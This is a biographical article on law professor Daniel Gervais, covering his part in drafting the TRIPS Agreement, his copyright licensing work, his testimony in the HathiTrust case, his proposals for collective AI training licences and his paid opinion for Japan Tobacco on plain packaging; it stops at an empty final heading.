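# Daniel Gervais: career from the TRIPS negotiations to Vanderbilt Law School

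## Legal training and the TRIPS negotiations

Daniel Gervais is a Canadian-born professor at Vanderbilt Law School in Nashville, Tennessee. His field is international intellectual property, meaning the treaties that govern copyright, patents, trademarks and related rights across borders. Lawyers know him chiefly for a treatise on the TRIPS Agreement, the 1994 treaty on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, which sets minimum standards that every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must meet. He came to full-time teaching only in 2001, after some sixteen years in law firms, international organizations and copyright licensing. His main posts:

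- 1985–1990: lawyer at Clark, Woods, Montreal
- 1990–1991: consultant and legal officer at the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), Geneva
- 1992–1995: World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), Geneva, where he became a head of section
- 1995–1996: assistant secretary general of CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, Paris
- 1997: consultant at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Paris
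- 1997–2000: vice-president at the Copyright Clearance Center, Massachusetts
- 2000–2001: partner at BCF, a Montreal law firm
- 2001–2008: professor, and for a time acting dean, at the University of Ottawa
- 2008 to the present: professor at Vanderbilt, where he now holds an endowed chair

Most of these dates come from Gervais himself or from institutions that employed him. The list follows his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2021, with the Clark, Woods years filled in from an earlier *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2012. Academia Europaea, a scholarly academy that elected him in 2012, puts several dates a year later in its entry *Daniel Gervais* and has the GATT post ending in 1992 rather than 1991. The difference in the GATT date matters because the last weeks of 1991 were a busy period in the TRIPS negotiations.

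### Education and practice in Montreal

Gervais earned his first law degree in 1984 and lists it under both McGill University and the University of Montreal. He then studied computer science at Montreal for a year and passed the Quebec bar in 1985. He received a master's degree in law from Montreal in 1987 and a diploma in international studies, with highest honours, in Geneva in 1989. He earned his doctorate from the University of Nantes in France in 1998, after his GATT work.

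His two CVs differ on the bar examination. The older one lists him as tied for first ("ex aequo") among more than 600 candidates. The newer one omits the tie and gives the number of candidates as more than 700. The older version is probably more reliable because it is more specific and less flattering. Both list the Quebec Bar Award, the Quebec Young Bar Award and the Paris Bar Prize.

He joined Clark, Woods as an associate in the year of the examination. He earned both the master's degree and the Geneva diploma during his years at the firm, so he must have studied while practicing or taken time away from practice. The diploma gave him a tie to Geneva, where GATT had its headquarters, a year before he went to work there.

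### Why intellectual property moved into trade talks

In the 1980s, most international intellectual property law still came from two treaties: the Paris Convention of 1883, for patents and trademarks, and the Berne Convention of 1886, for copyright. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, administered both. GATT, a separate trade treaty with a secretariat in Geneva, contained very little about patents or copyright. The WTO replaced GATT in 1995.

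The fullest account of how intellectual property became part of trade negotiations is *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a collection of participants' memoirs compiled for the WTO. In it, Adrian Otten, who ran the GATT secretariat's TRIPS team, describes what the older system lacked. The existing patent and trademark treaties set few minimum standards for what countries had to protect, with which rights and exceptions, and for how long. They did little to make countries enforce those rights at home, and governments had no working procedure for settling intellectual property disputes with each other. GATT did have dispute panels, and in its negotiating rounds a country could make concessions on patents in return for concessions on textiles or farm goods.

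The United States pushed hardest to bring intellectual property into trade talks. In 1978 it proposed a GATT code against counterfeit goods, which only the European Communities supported. By the mid-1980s, when the dollar had nearly doubled from its 1978 low, American industry was blaming weak intellectual property protection abroad for lost sales. A 1984 statute allowed the government to retaliate against countries whose protection it found inadequate. When ministers opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks at Punta del Este in September 1986, the mandate covered "trade-related aspects" of intellectual property, a phrase nobody could define with much confidence.

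Many developing countries held that standards of intellectual property protection belonged in WIPO, if anywhere. The argument lasted two years, until these countries agreed in April 1989 to negotiate on the full range of issues, from standards to enforcement and dispute settlement, as part of a package that also covered textiles and agriculture. In return, the agreed text included a promise to consider the public policy aims behind national laws, and it left open whether the result would come under GATT.

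American pressure makes it unclear how free that choice was. A.V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator for much of the period, recalled that the threat of American retaliation hung over his country's exports "like a Damocles' sword". *How 'Dialogue Of The Deaf' Produced A Sound Tool For Policy-Making* (Ungphakorn, 2015), a review of the memoirs, highlights this line. The WTO published the memoirs for the treaty's twentieth anniversary and their tone is mostly warm, which gives Ganesan's admission more weight. He also came to think TRIPS "a blessing in disguise" for India, and Otten stresses that rich countries often disagreed with each other as sharply as with poor ones, especially on copyright, but India still negotiated under the threat of retaliation.

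### The drafts, 1990 to 1994

By mid-May 1990, the European Communities, the United States, a group of developing countries, Switzerland and Japan had each submitted a draft legal text. The chairman of the negotiating group, the Swedish ambassador Lars Anell, had the secretariat merge them into one composite document, which marked competing wordings with square brackets and did not try to settle any difference of substance. It was circulated informally on 12 June, four weeks after the Japanese paper.

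Anell's text of 23 July 1990, which he sent to the body overseeing the talks on goods, was the first of six revisions that year. It was still a menu of options more than a draft treaty. The later revisions read increasingly like law, and the clause on what a country must patent gives an idea of how that happened. Gervais, in *Expert Report of Daniel J. Gervais*, traced it for the Canadian government in an arbitration that the drug company Eli Lilly brought against Canada:

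1. In July 1990 an invention had to be new, had to be "unobvious or involve an inventive step", and had to be "useful or industrially applicable". Brackets still surrounded the question of which inventions the rule covered.
2. In October negotiators replaced "industrially applicable" with "capable of industrial application", which is closer to the usual European wording.
3. In November someone tried adding "useful" in parentheses. The idea failed, and a footnote took its place, under which a country may treat the European and American terms as synonyms.

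Nobody defined either term. Gervais was arguing one side of a case when he described this, but the drafts are public, so anyone can check how the wording changed.

The revision of 23 November 1990 went to the ministers who met in Brussels in December to finish the whole Round. It had largely common language on trademarks, industrial designs and enforcement. About 25 substantive issues remained, including most of the hard questions on patents and on geographical indications, the protected place names used for wines and other products. Ministers did not finish working through them. Latin American farm exporters decided that the offers on agriculture were too weak, the meeting broke up, and Argentina's minister burst into the TRIPS negotiators' room to make them stop.

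Serious work resumed in the autumn of 1991, much of it in a group of ten developed and ten developing countries. The central issue was medicines. Many countries granted no patents on pharmaceutical products and relied on generic copies, made at home or imported. If they had to grant such patents, they wanted to know how long they could wait and when a government could license a product without the patent owner's consent. They also wanted to know whether an owner could block imports of goods already sold abroad, an issue lawyers call exhaustion. Exhaustion was the last point the negotiators dealt with, in the early hours of 19 December. Anell then decided the three remaining points himself: extra protection for the place names of spirits, the length of the transition periods, and some details of the transition for drug and farm-chemical patents. On 20 December 1991 GATT's director-general,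 Arthur Dunkel, issued the result as part of a complete draft for the Round, known as the Dunkel draft.

The TRIPS text then barely changed for two years while governments fought over other issues. Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, faults the memoirs for leaving out the November 1992 agreement on agriculture between the United States and the European Communities, without which he thinks there would have been no TRIPS. In late 1993 negotiators made two substantive changes. They added paragraphs on "non-violation" complaints, in which a government claims to have lost an expected benefit even though nobody broke a rule, and they narrowed compulsory licensing for semiconductor technology. Governments signed the treaty in Marrakesh on 15 April 1994, and it took effect with the new WTO in 1995.

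### The secretariat, and Gervais's part in it

Gervais worked for the secretariat, which served both the chairman and all the governments. According to Otten, the TRIPS team recorded the results of meetings, wrote background studies, gave Anell speaking notes and ideas for making progress, and prepared the first version of each draft. Anell then circulated these non-binding drafts on his own responsibility.

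Thomas Cottier, who led for Switzerland, had instructions from his government and the backing of an industry association, and his main goal was patents for drugs and chemicals. As a negotiator, he could trade one point for another or refuse, which a GATT official could not. Otten writes that the secretariat had no stake in the specifics of the outcome, only in reaching one that was legally coherent. That seems fair, except that until late 1991 some governments wanted most of the agreement housed outside GATT, and GATT's own staff were not obviously disinterested on that question. Cottier calls them "very able and neutral". Still, the role was a sensitive one. Intellectual Property Watch's *New Book Launched at WTO* (2015) reports that a speaker at the launch of the memoirs said a secretariat has to earn that role.

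Writing a merged text also takes more judgment than one might expect of a secretariat, because someone has to decide which differences are substantive and which are only in the wording.

Independent evidence of Gervais's part in this comes from three contributors to Watal and Taubman. Otten lists him among the "talented officers" on the team, with Matthijs Geuze and Arvind Subramanian, and Cottier mentions the same three. Geuze, who is the most precise, recalls that he, Otten, Subramanian and Gervais prepared the composite draft of June 1990, all reporting to the division's director, David Hartridge. Geuze and Gervais then went through the whole document together for a final check, with what Otten called "a very fine comb".

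These recollections date from 25 years later, and two are by former colleagues. But Cottier was a negotiator on the other side, and there is little apparent reason for anyone to invent a proofreading session. The recollections establish that Gervais helped to write the document from which the textual negotiation started. Neither Otten nor Geuze credits him with a particular clause or compromise, as one would expect given his job.

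Short biographies of Gervais tend to compress this history. Vanderbilt Law School's *Daniel Gervais appointed to Milton R. Underwood Chair in Law* describes him as a young lawyer "in the room" while governments negotiated TRIPS. That is accurate for 1990 and 1991, when nearly all of the text was produced. He missed the long quarrel over the mandate before that, and he was at WIPO by 1993, when the last changes were made. His CVs give only years, so they don't show whether he was still at GATT on the final night in December 1991. Gervais describes his role more carefully in Vanderbilt Law School's *TRIPS Agreement Drafting History and Analysis*, where he says he was there as one of the secretariat staff who were "facilitating the discussion".

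Negotiations also took place in many separate rooms, and Otten says that the secretariat and even the chairman saw only a small part of them. Geuze gives the example of the clause on patents for plants and animals, which a group of delegations worked out among themselves and brought to Anell late in the talks. When Anell asked why it differed from earlier drafts, the Canadian negotiator John Gero replied only that everyone who had negotiated it could accept it. The text went into the Dunkel draft unchanged. A former official can reconstruct the sequence of drafts very well, as Gervais later did in his treatise, without knowing what the parties to such a bargain intended.

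bepress' *About Daniel J Gervais*, a profile on an academic repository, describes him as "actively involved" in the negotiations. This is accurate, since he helped assemble the composite draft. He did not negotiate for Canada, although readers who know he is Canadian might assume from this description that he did.

The description "WTO legal officer" is an anachronism, because the WTO opened in 1995, the year Gervais left WIPO for CISAC. *Prof. D.J. Gervais*, from IViR, the information law institute at the University of Amsterdam, correctly lists him as "Legal Officer at the GATT (now WTO)". *Professor Daniel Gervais*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry, makes a larger error by stating that he spent ten years as a legal officer at the WTO. The American Law Institute divides the ten years among the WTO, WIPO, CISAC and the Copyright Clearance Center, which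 fits the decade from 1990 to 2000. Gervais spent about two of those years at GATT.

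## Copyright licensing work at WIPO, CISAC and the Copyright Clearance Center

Gervais spent most of the rest of the 1990s working on copyright licensing, first at WIPO and then at organizations that license copyrighted works or represent groups that do. His later work as an expert witness and his proposal for licensing books and articles to AI developers both draw on this experience.

### The posts, 1992 to 2001

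At WIPO, Gervais headed the Copyright Projects Section. His *Expert Report of Professor Daniel Gervais*, written in 2012 for a lawsuit over scanned library books, describes the job as helping various countries set up collective management organizations or improve existing ones. These organizations license many owners' copyrights together, collect the fees and distribute them.

In 1995 Gervais moved to Paris to work for CISAC, the federation to which most music licensing bodies belong. He stayed about a year. By 1999 CISAC had 180 members in 95 countries or territories, and 129 of those members handled music, according to a WIPO background paper by Tarja Koskinen-Olsson, who ran a Finnish licensing body. In 1997 Gervais was a consultant at the OECD, also in Paris. His CV lists a 1999 OECD report on intellectual property practices in biotechnology, which presumably came out of that work.

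He then joined the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in Danvers, Massachusetts, where he became vice-president for international matters. CCC is the US collective management organization for photocopying and digital reuse of text. During these years he was vice-chairman of IFRRO, the federation of organizations like CCC, and chaired its New Technologies Committee. IFRRO was much smaller than CISAC, with 33 reproduction rights organizations as members in 1999.

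Sources differ on whether Gervais was assistant or deputy secretary general of CISAC. Biographical notes in his *Electronic Rights Management and Digital Identifier Systems* (1999) and *Collective Management of Copyright and Neighbouring Rights in Canada* (2002) use "assistant", while Academia Europaea uses "deputy". The 2012 expert report uses "deputy" in its text and "assistant" in the attached CV. "Assistant" is probably right, because the two biographical notes were written closest to his time at CISAC.

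The date he left CCC is less certain. It is given as 2000 in his CVs and 2001 by Academia Europaea. A later version of the 1999 article, which he prepared for a WIPO committee, lists him as both a CCC vice-president and a partner at the Montreal firm Brouillette, Charpentier, Fortin (BCF). The two jobs evidently overlapped, and he may have left CCC gradually. In March 1999 his CCC title was director of international relations rather than vice-president. The note from that month also lists him as director-general of the International Video Federation, a post missing from his 2012 CV.

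### How collective licensing works

A radio station plays hundreds of songs a day, and each song may have several owners. Negotiating with all of them would cost more than the licences are worth. IFRRO's statutes recommend collective management where "the individual exercise of rights is impracticable", and Gervais calls this the essence of the system. In the expert report he explains how an organization of this kind operates:

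1. It obtains authority over a repertory, meaning a large stock of works. Owners may grant the authority by contract, or a statute may confer it.
2. Somebody sets the rates. Depending on the country and the right, this may be the legislature, a court or the owners themselves.
3. Users sign licences. A blanket licence covers the whole repertory, usually for an annual fee. A transactional licence covers one work and one use, such as a book chapter in a packet of course readings.
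4. Users report what they used. Radio stations hand over computer logs. Bars and hotels can't easily do that, so the organization may survey a sample of them and extrapolate.
5. The organization matches the reports to works and owners, and pays the owners.
6. Organizations in different countries exchange repertories. The one in country A lets the one in country B license A's works to users in B, and the reverse.

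His report includes a case in which Congress fixed the last part of the calculation. SoundExchange collects royalties when services such as internet radio play sound recordings to listeners who do not choose the individual tracks. Copyright Royalty Judges set the rates. Under the statute, 50% of the money goes to the owner of the recording (usually a record company), 45% to the featured artists, and 5% to an administrator who pays the other performers, such as session musicians and backing vocalists. Songwriters get none of this money because the song is a separate work from the recording, and other organizations license it.

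Publishers and authors register their works with CCC voluntarily and set the fee for each use. CCC also sells annual repertory licences to businesses and universities. It reported paying copyright owners more than $171 million in the year to June 2011.

Gervais acknowledged in 2002 that most collective licensing schemes value every work in the repertory alike, which may be unfair to people whose work would fetch a higher price. Usage reports correct this only in part, because a popular article earns money more often but no more per use.

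### The 1999 paper on electronic rights management

Gervais first prepared this study of copyright licensing software for a WIPO advisory committee that met in Geneva in December 1998. Such a system needs a database of works and their owners, and a tool that grants licences. He considered a system truly electronic only if a user could search for a work, request a licence and receive it without human intervention. Many systems described as electronic had only replaced letters and faxes with e-mail.

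The main obstacle was identifying individual works. ISBNs and ISSNs identify whole books and journals, not their chapters or articles. The music industry had a code for individual recordings, but after more than ten years fewer than half of the recordings on the market carried it. Gervais saw promise in the Digital Object Identifier, which publishers had launched in 1997, because it could contain any existing number and its owner could redirect the link when rights changed hands.

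Even a perfect numbering system would not show who owned the rights to a work. Library records name the original publisher, who may since have sold the rights, and no standard existed for recording ownership or licences. Territorial limits on rights made the problem worse. Gervais gives the example of an author who has granted digital rights to a Hungarian publisher, and a French company that downloads the work from a site the publisher has approved. The publisher may have no right to license use in France, and may not know that the customer is there.

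Gervais recommended making the competing systems work together, since he did not expect any single standard to be adopted worldwide, and suggested that WIPO host the discussion. He also thought intermediaries could help protect privacy. For example, the Copyright Clearance Center told journal publishers how often the pharmaceutical industry as a whole had copied an article, without naming the company that wanted it.

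Gervais worked for CCC when he published this paper, and he included its online service among the working examples. He thought that existing licensing bodies, which had relevant experience, might be the best ones to run such systems. Most of the paper, though, is an inventory of codes and databases, and its findings about ownership records did not reflect especially well on anyone in licensing.

### The HathiTrust case

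In 2004 several American research universities began letting Google scan the books in their libraries. In 2008 thirteen universities announced HathiTrust, a shared repository for the copies, which held about 10 million digital volumes by 2012. Many were still in copyright, and nobody had asked the owners for permission. The Authors Guild and several foreign writers' associations sued in September 2011. The libraries relied on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission or payment. Courts applying the rule consider, among other factors, how the copying affects the market for the work.

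The plaintiffs hired Gervais at $400 an hour to give evidence on that market. He thought that if the copying was not fair use, one or more collective organizations would license it, probably under a system that owners had to opt into. If the copying was fair use and became widespread, he thought it would harm or impede the development of such a system.

Gervais based his argument partly on history. American broadcasters were considered "pirates" until performing rights organizations licensed the music they broadcast. In 1917 the Supreme Court held that a restaurant played music "for profit" even though diners paid only for the meal, and Gervais credits the decision with helping to create a market for performance licences. In his account, licensing often follows infringement, once a court or legislature has decided that users must pay.

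He also described what other countries were doing. Norway's national library was digitizing the country's literature under an agreement with the local licensing body. Readers could view protected books on screen but not download or print them, and the library paid 0.56 kroner a page each year, then about nine cents. At that rate, a million 300-page books would cost about $27 million a year. The agreement relied on extended collective licensing. Under this system, once a substantial number of owners have joined a scheme, the law applies it to all other owners in the same category, usually with a right to opt out. France had passed an opt-out law for out-of-print books, and Google had recently agreed to scan books under licence from French publishers. Gervais said he supported digital libraries and that his concern was payment.

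The Authors Guild complained in its brief that the libraries were taking away owners' choice about whether to join "existing or new licensing opportunities". The libraries replied that searching a book does not replace buying it, and they disputed that licensing on this scale was practical. Their expert, the economist Joel Waldfogel, estimated the costs in *Declaration of Professor Joel Waldfogel*, and the trial judge drew on his estimate. In its own case over the same scanning, Google (2013) dismissed the prospect of a new market as "legally irrelevant and factually unfounded".

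Judge Harold Baer ruled for the libraries in October 2012. Publishers Weekly's *Second Circuit Upholds HathiTrust Verdict* reports that he could not imagine a definition of fair use that would require him to shut down such an "invaluable contribution". On appeal, in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit upheld the search tool and the access for readers with print disabilities, but sent back a narrower question about preservation copies. It held that lost licence fees count as market harm only when the new use substitutes for the original, and that full-text search does not. Syfert's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust*, an index of later citations, includes a judicial summary of the case on this point.

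Gervais's first prediction may well have been correct, but the court did not test it, because it concerned what would happen if the libraries lost and the judges had to decide whether they should lose. Any unpaid use deprives the owner of a possible fee. If courts counted every such fee, the market factor would always favour the owner, so they need some way of deciding which fees matter.

The Norwegian comparison also had a weakness, because Norwegians could read the books on screen, while HathiTrust's search tool generally showed none of the text. And the kind of opt-in system he expected could not license "orphan works", whose owners nobody can find. Extended licensing covers them in principle, but according to a summary on Matthew Sag's website, the legal scholar Ariel Katz thinks it does nothing to solve the underlying problem.

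Gervais also gave a deposition for the plaintiffs in the Google case in 2012. Google won that one as well.

### Return to CCC and the proposal for AI

The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) elected Gervais to its board of directors in April 2024. Its chief executive, Tracey Armstrong, said his insights would help as the company created AI licences (Copyright Clearance Center, *CCC Appoints Dr. Daniel J. Gervais to its Board of Directors*, 2024). On 1 July, CCC added AI rights to the annual licence it sells to businesses (Publishers Weekly, *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI*). A CCC executive said the company had consulted customers and publishers for 18 months (Publishers Weekly, *How Copyright Clearance Center's Michael Healy Advocates for Responsible AI*, 2024).

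In June 2023, Gervais wrote *Collective Licensing and AI*, a memo headed "prepared for Copyright Clearance Center" (CCC). He spoke at a CCC event on AI licensing that October, and in 2024 he published an article on AI training with three co-authors, including CCC's general counsel, Catherine Zaller Rowland. CCC also published his 2026 paper on the subject.

CCC sells the kind of licence that these papers recommend, so Gervais's connection to it may matter to readers. CCC's web page for the memo mentions his earlier vice-presidency. The announcement of his election omits it and calls the memo an "article", and the title page of the 2026 paper gives only his Vanderbilt chair. However, he was already recommending collective licensing for digital uses in 2002, when he was a professor in Ottawa and no AI product was involved.

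In the memo, Gervais (2023) describes how developers copy a large body of text, convert it into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and often keep the copy for reuse. He argues that a lasting copy needs permission, which can come from the owner, a collective organization or an exception in the law.

Under the "three-step test" in the Berne Convention and the TRIPS Agreement, a copyright exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A WTO panel decided in 2000 that licensing is a form of normal exploitation, and some AI companies already pay for training data. Gervais concludes that no country may exempt unlimited copying for AI, and that the demand for material will exceed whatever the exceptions allow, so licences have to cover the rest. Large publishers can negotiate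 their own licences, while collective organizations, which have cross-border agreements, can serve everyone else.

Gervais rejects the argument that machines use works only as "data" and so cannot infringe. He says that if this were right, a machine could translate any published book without permission, and its output could compete with what people write.

The memo's argument is weakest where it moves from treaty law to licensing. The three-step test binds governments, and only WTO members can bring complaints under TRIPS, so a publisher cannot use the test to sue an AI company at the WTO. The memo's annex also lists broad exceptions in Japan and Singapore, and Singapore's law voids contract terms that would take the exception away. Licensing may therefore have a much smaller gap to fill in some countries than in others.

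Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, rely more on legal uncertainty. More than 50 American lawsuits over AI training and outputs were pending in October 2025, and a ruling in one country does not bind courts in another. They accept that direct deals, such as OpenAI's with News Corp and the *Financial Times*, suit owners of large, valuable catalogues, and they propose voluntary collective licences for other owners. They answer the objection that fair use makes licences unnecessary by arguing that exceptions are vague and depend on the facts of each case, so a licence is useful even to a company that doubts it needs one. Such a licence is in effect insurance, which is a sensible product while the law is unsettled, but a clear ruling that training is fair use would remove much of the reason to buy it in the United States.

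The main practical objection concerns scale, and Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, credits it to the Berkeley copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson. A music user deals with a handful of collective organizations, but AI developers draw on every kind of content, and simple access to all of it will be hard to arrange. Distributing the money looks harder still, because nobody can readily log which of millions of training texts contributed to a model's answer, the way a radio station can log the songs it plays. Gervais and Finlay acknowledge that licensing bodies will need new ways to track and allocate uses by language models, but don't say how these would work. Without such data, a licensing body would have to use a rough rule, such as an equal payment for each work, which would lead to the unfairness that Gervais described in 2002.

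The proposal looks most workable for companies' internal use, where an employee gives an AI system an identifiable article to summarize. CCC's 2024 licence covers this use, which is close to the photocopying CCC has licensed for decades. Licences for training commercial models are newer. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has launched one, and a WIPO conference document describes a voluntary licence from CCC that is open to AI providers.

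American law has not settled whether AI developers need copyright licenses. Two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic later settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which concerned a legal search tool trained on a rival's case summaries, a trial judge rejected fair use in February 2025. The Third Circuit also rejected it on appeal in September 2026, but distinguished the tool from generative AI and did not decide the question for generative AI.

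## The TRIPS treatise and other writing used in disputes and lawmaking

Gervais published a long commentary on the TRIPS Agreement in 1998, while he was at the Copyright Clearance Center, and has revised it four times. He says several courts have cited the book or his articles. Tobacco companies have also used his work. One of them paid for a legal opinion that brought him into the dispute over plain packaging, one of the most closely followed cases under TRIPS.

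### The treatise

The first edition, *The TRIPS agreement* (Gervais, 1998), had 444 pages. The book goes through the treaty article by article. According to a library summary of the second edition (Gervais, 2003), each entry traces how the provision evolved in the negotiations, then covers the difficulties in interpreting it and the points a practitioner has to consider.

| Edition | Pages | Notable contents |
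|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 444 | Commentary on each article, with its negotiating history |
| 2003 | 580 | Sections on access to medicine, electronic commerce and traditional knowledge |
| 2008 | 785 | More on WTO disputes about TRIPS |
| 2012 | 938 | A fuller drafting history, and a grid comparing what countries first wanted with what they got |
| 2021 | 954 | Reorganized commentary, and a new part on the WTO's later work on TRIPS |

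These page counts leave out the front matter, which takes up almost a hundred pages in the latest edition. A French version came out in 2010 and an Asian edition in 2012.

According to the publisher's description of *The TRIPS Agreement* (Sweet & Maxwell, 2021), the fifth edition prints deleted wording struck through beside the current text, so readers can see what the negotiators changed. There is no sign of a sixth edition, and in October 2026 Sweet & Maxwell was still selling the fifth, at £428 for the printed and electronic versions together.

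The first edition cost £105 and had 274 pages of text, plus appendices. *Book Review*, a notice in *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, called it "a masterpiece of selection", given the eight years of negotiation it had to draw on, and predicted that it would be invaluable to people who advise on the treaty or administer it. Later editions are longer.

IPTango, an intellectual property blog, announced the fifth edition, quoting Gervais's description of it as "a major rewrite". Antony Taubman of the WTO, who co-edited the negotiators' memoirs, wrote the foreword. This suggests that the organization's specialists take the book seriously, though a foreword is not an independent review.

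### When earlier drafts count

Gervais told Vanderbilt Law School that he wrote the book because lawyers and judges would need to understand "the original intent of the TRIPS rules". International law gives original intent a smaller role than this suggests. WTO panels follow the two steps for interpreting treaties set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 then allows the interpreter to confirm that meaning with "supplementary means", including the treaty's preparatory work. These can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result, so a clear text prevails over a draft that conflicts with it.

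Gervais noticed that some WTO panels were using earlier drafts of TRIPS to help interpret the agreement. The panel members had these drafts but the lawyers arguing before them did not, so a lawyer could lose a point because of a document he had never seen. Gervais added a fuller drafting history to the 2012 edition of his treatise so that every WTO member would have the drafts.

Article 20, on trademarks, shows what the method can do. It provides that the use of a trademark in trade "shall not be unjustifiably encumbered by special requirements". Its examples include making an owner use the mark in a special form, or in a way that makes it harder to tell one company's goods from another's. Gervais found three drafts of the clause:

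1. The first had "unjustifiably" in square brackets, as disputed wording.
2. The second left the word out.
3. The third put it back.

He concluded that the drafters had thought very hard about the word "unjustifiably", which is unusual in intellectual property treaties. That seems right, because Article 20 without it would forbid every special requirement that burdens a trademark, and the negotiators had a draft that did this and moved away from it. But the final text already implies that a government may impose a justified burden, so the drafts only confirm what an interpreter would conclude under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. They don't show how good the justification must be or which side has to prove it. The plain packaging case later raised both questions.

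### Citations in court

According to Gervais's CV, two US Supreme Court cases cited earlier editions of the treatise. *Golan v. Holder* concerned a 1994 statute that restored copyright in foreign works that Americans had been free to use. The Court upheld the statute in January 2012 (the CV gives 2011, the year of the argument). Gervais says the Court also cited a short article he published in 2011 about the limits the Berne Convention placed on Congress. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the Court sided with a student who had bought textbooks more cheaply abroad and resold them in the United States. The case was about exhaustion, which TRIPS leaves to each country.

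The Court decided *Golan* under the US Constitution and *Kirtsaeng* under the US Copyright Act, so a treatise on TRIPS could give the judges international background but could not settle either case. The CV also lists citations by several Advocates General, who advise the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it does not name the cases.

His work relates more directly to the result in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). According to his CV, the Chief Justice of Canada cited his 2002 article "Feist Goes Global", which had won an award from the Copyright Society of the USA. The title refers to *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 case in which the US Supreme Court held that an alphabetical telephone directory was not original enough for copyright. Some courts had protected compilations because of the work that went into them, an approach known as "sweat of the brow",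 but *Feist* required at least a little creativity.

Gervais compared the idea of originality in common law and civil law countries and argued that the *Feist* approach could work internationally. He favoured a test of whether the author had made creative choices, meaning choices not dictated by the work's function, the technique used or standard practice. A directory listing every subscriber from A to Z involves no such choice, however long it took to compile.

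In *CCH*, legal publishers sued over a law library that photocopied cases for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada first had to decide whether the publishers' headnotes and edited reports were original. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin rejected labour alone as too low a standard, as Gervais had. She rejected creativity as too high, because it suggested that a work must be novel, like a patented invention. To be original in Canada, a work must result from skill and judgment that is more than mechanical. The publishers' material met this standard, but they lost because the copying was fair dealing, Canada's narrower counterpart to fair use.

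The court did not adopt the standard that Gervais recommended. The two standards are closer than their names suggest, since the court defined judgment partly as comparing different possible options, which is much like making choices. They would still give different results in some cases. For example, an indexer who carefully follows professional practice exercises skill and judgment but may make no creative choice in Gervais's sense.

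The CV lists one more Canadian citation from 2004. In a case on whether internet providers owed royalties for music that passed through their systems, the majority cited his 2001 comparison of how five countries' laws treated music online.

### Geographical indications and the Geneva Act

TRIPS called for negotiations on an international register of protected place names (geographical indications) for wines, but the talks stalled. WIPO already ran a register under the Lisbon Agreement of 1958, but that treaty had few members and suited countries with a dedicated system for place names better than countries like the United States that rely on trademark law.

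In a 2010 article, "Reinventing Lisbon", Gervais argued for adding a protocol to the Lisbon Agreement. In 2015, governments adopted the Geneva Act, which revised the agreement and extended it to geographical indications in general. Gervais states in his CV that negotiators used his article in preparing the new treaty, but he doesn't identify who used it or which provisions it affected. The claim is plausible because the article addressed the same problem five years earlier, but there is little other evidence for it.

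He seems to have had reservations about the result. He titled a 2015 article on the Geneva Act and the common law "Irreconcilable Differences?", and gave a later chapter, written with Matthew Slider, the subtitle "Controversial Negotiation; Controversial Result".

### The opinion for Japan Tobacco

According to TobaccoTactics, the law firm LALIVE drew extensively on Gervais's treatise in July 2009, when it was helping Philip Morris International set out its objections to plain packaging laws. Tobacco companies had been preparing legal arguments against such laws for years by December 2012, when Australia became the first country to require cigarettes to be sold in drab olive packs with large health warnings and the brand name in a standard typeface.

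On 30 November 2010 Gervais completed a legal opinion on tobacco packaging rules under TRIPS and the Paris Convention. The opinion acknowledged that Japan Tobacco International had paid for it. He wrote that it "aims to present a neutral view" and reflected his personal analysis. In 2012 the company included the opinion in its response to a British government consultation to support its claim that plain packaging would break WTO rules.

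The passages that TobaccoTactics quotes make a more limited argument:

1. Plain packaging is an encumbrance by special requirement, so Article 20 applies.
2. The government must then show, with relevant evidence, that the measure will achieve its legitimate public policy objectives.
3. To the extent that it cannot, the measure "can be expected to be found incompatible with TRIPS".

TobaccoTactics introduces the passage with only the last phrase, which makes a conditional conclusion look unconditional. The website is a campaigning source, and it also dates the treatise's first publication to 2008, ten years too late. Even with the condition, the opinion works against the government in practice, because Gervais gave it the burden of proof. Whoever carries that burden loses when the evidence is unclear, and evidence about a new public health measure is bound to be incomplete, especially before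 any country has tried it.

The treatise was blunter, according to TobaccoTactics, which quotes it as stating that a plain packaging measure "completely ignores the balance" TRIPS is meant to strike between private rights and the public interest. TobaccoTactics cites the third edition, of November 2008. If that date is right, Gervais held this view two years before Japan Tobacco paid for an opinion. LALIVE's use of the book in 2009 is consistent with that date. In that case, the money probably didn't create his position, but the company hired someone who had already published a view in its favour, which makes the description "neutral" questionable.

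### The academic exchange

Mitchell reached the opposite conclusion in *Australia's Move to the Plain Packaging of Cigarettes and Its WTO Compatibility*. He considered plain packaging permissible under Article 20 and thought fear of violating TRIPS should not deter governments. In 2013 Gervais responded to Mitchell and two other scholars, Mark Davison and Tania Voon, in the *Australian Intellectual Property Journal*. Davison replied in the same volume, in an article that Edward Elgar lists as "A Response to Professor Gervais". That year Gervais and the New Zealand scholar Susy Frankel also wrote a longer article on how to interpret the relevant parts of TRIPS.

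His comments to Vanderbilt Law School from about that time leave the question more open than the sentence in the treatise does. He thought the packaging made it harder for Marlboro to distinguish its cigarettes from Camel's, and that many observers considered this an encumbrance. The case might then depend on whether reducing smoking-related illness and its costs justified removing the logos. A panel would probably have to decide what justification required. The law school's article presents him as a leading authority on the treaty but omits the opinion for Japan Tobacco, which readers would have wanted to know about.

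### The WTO rulings

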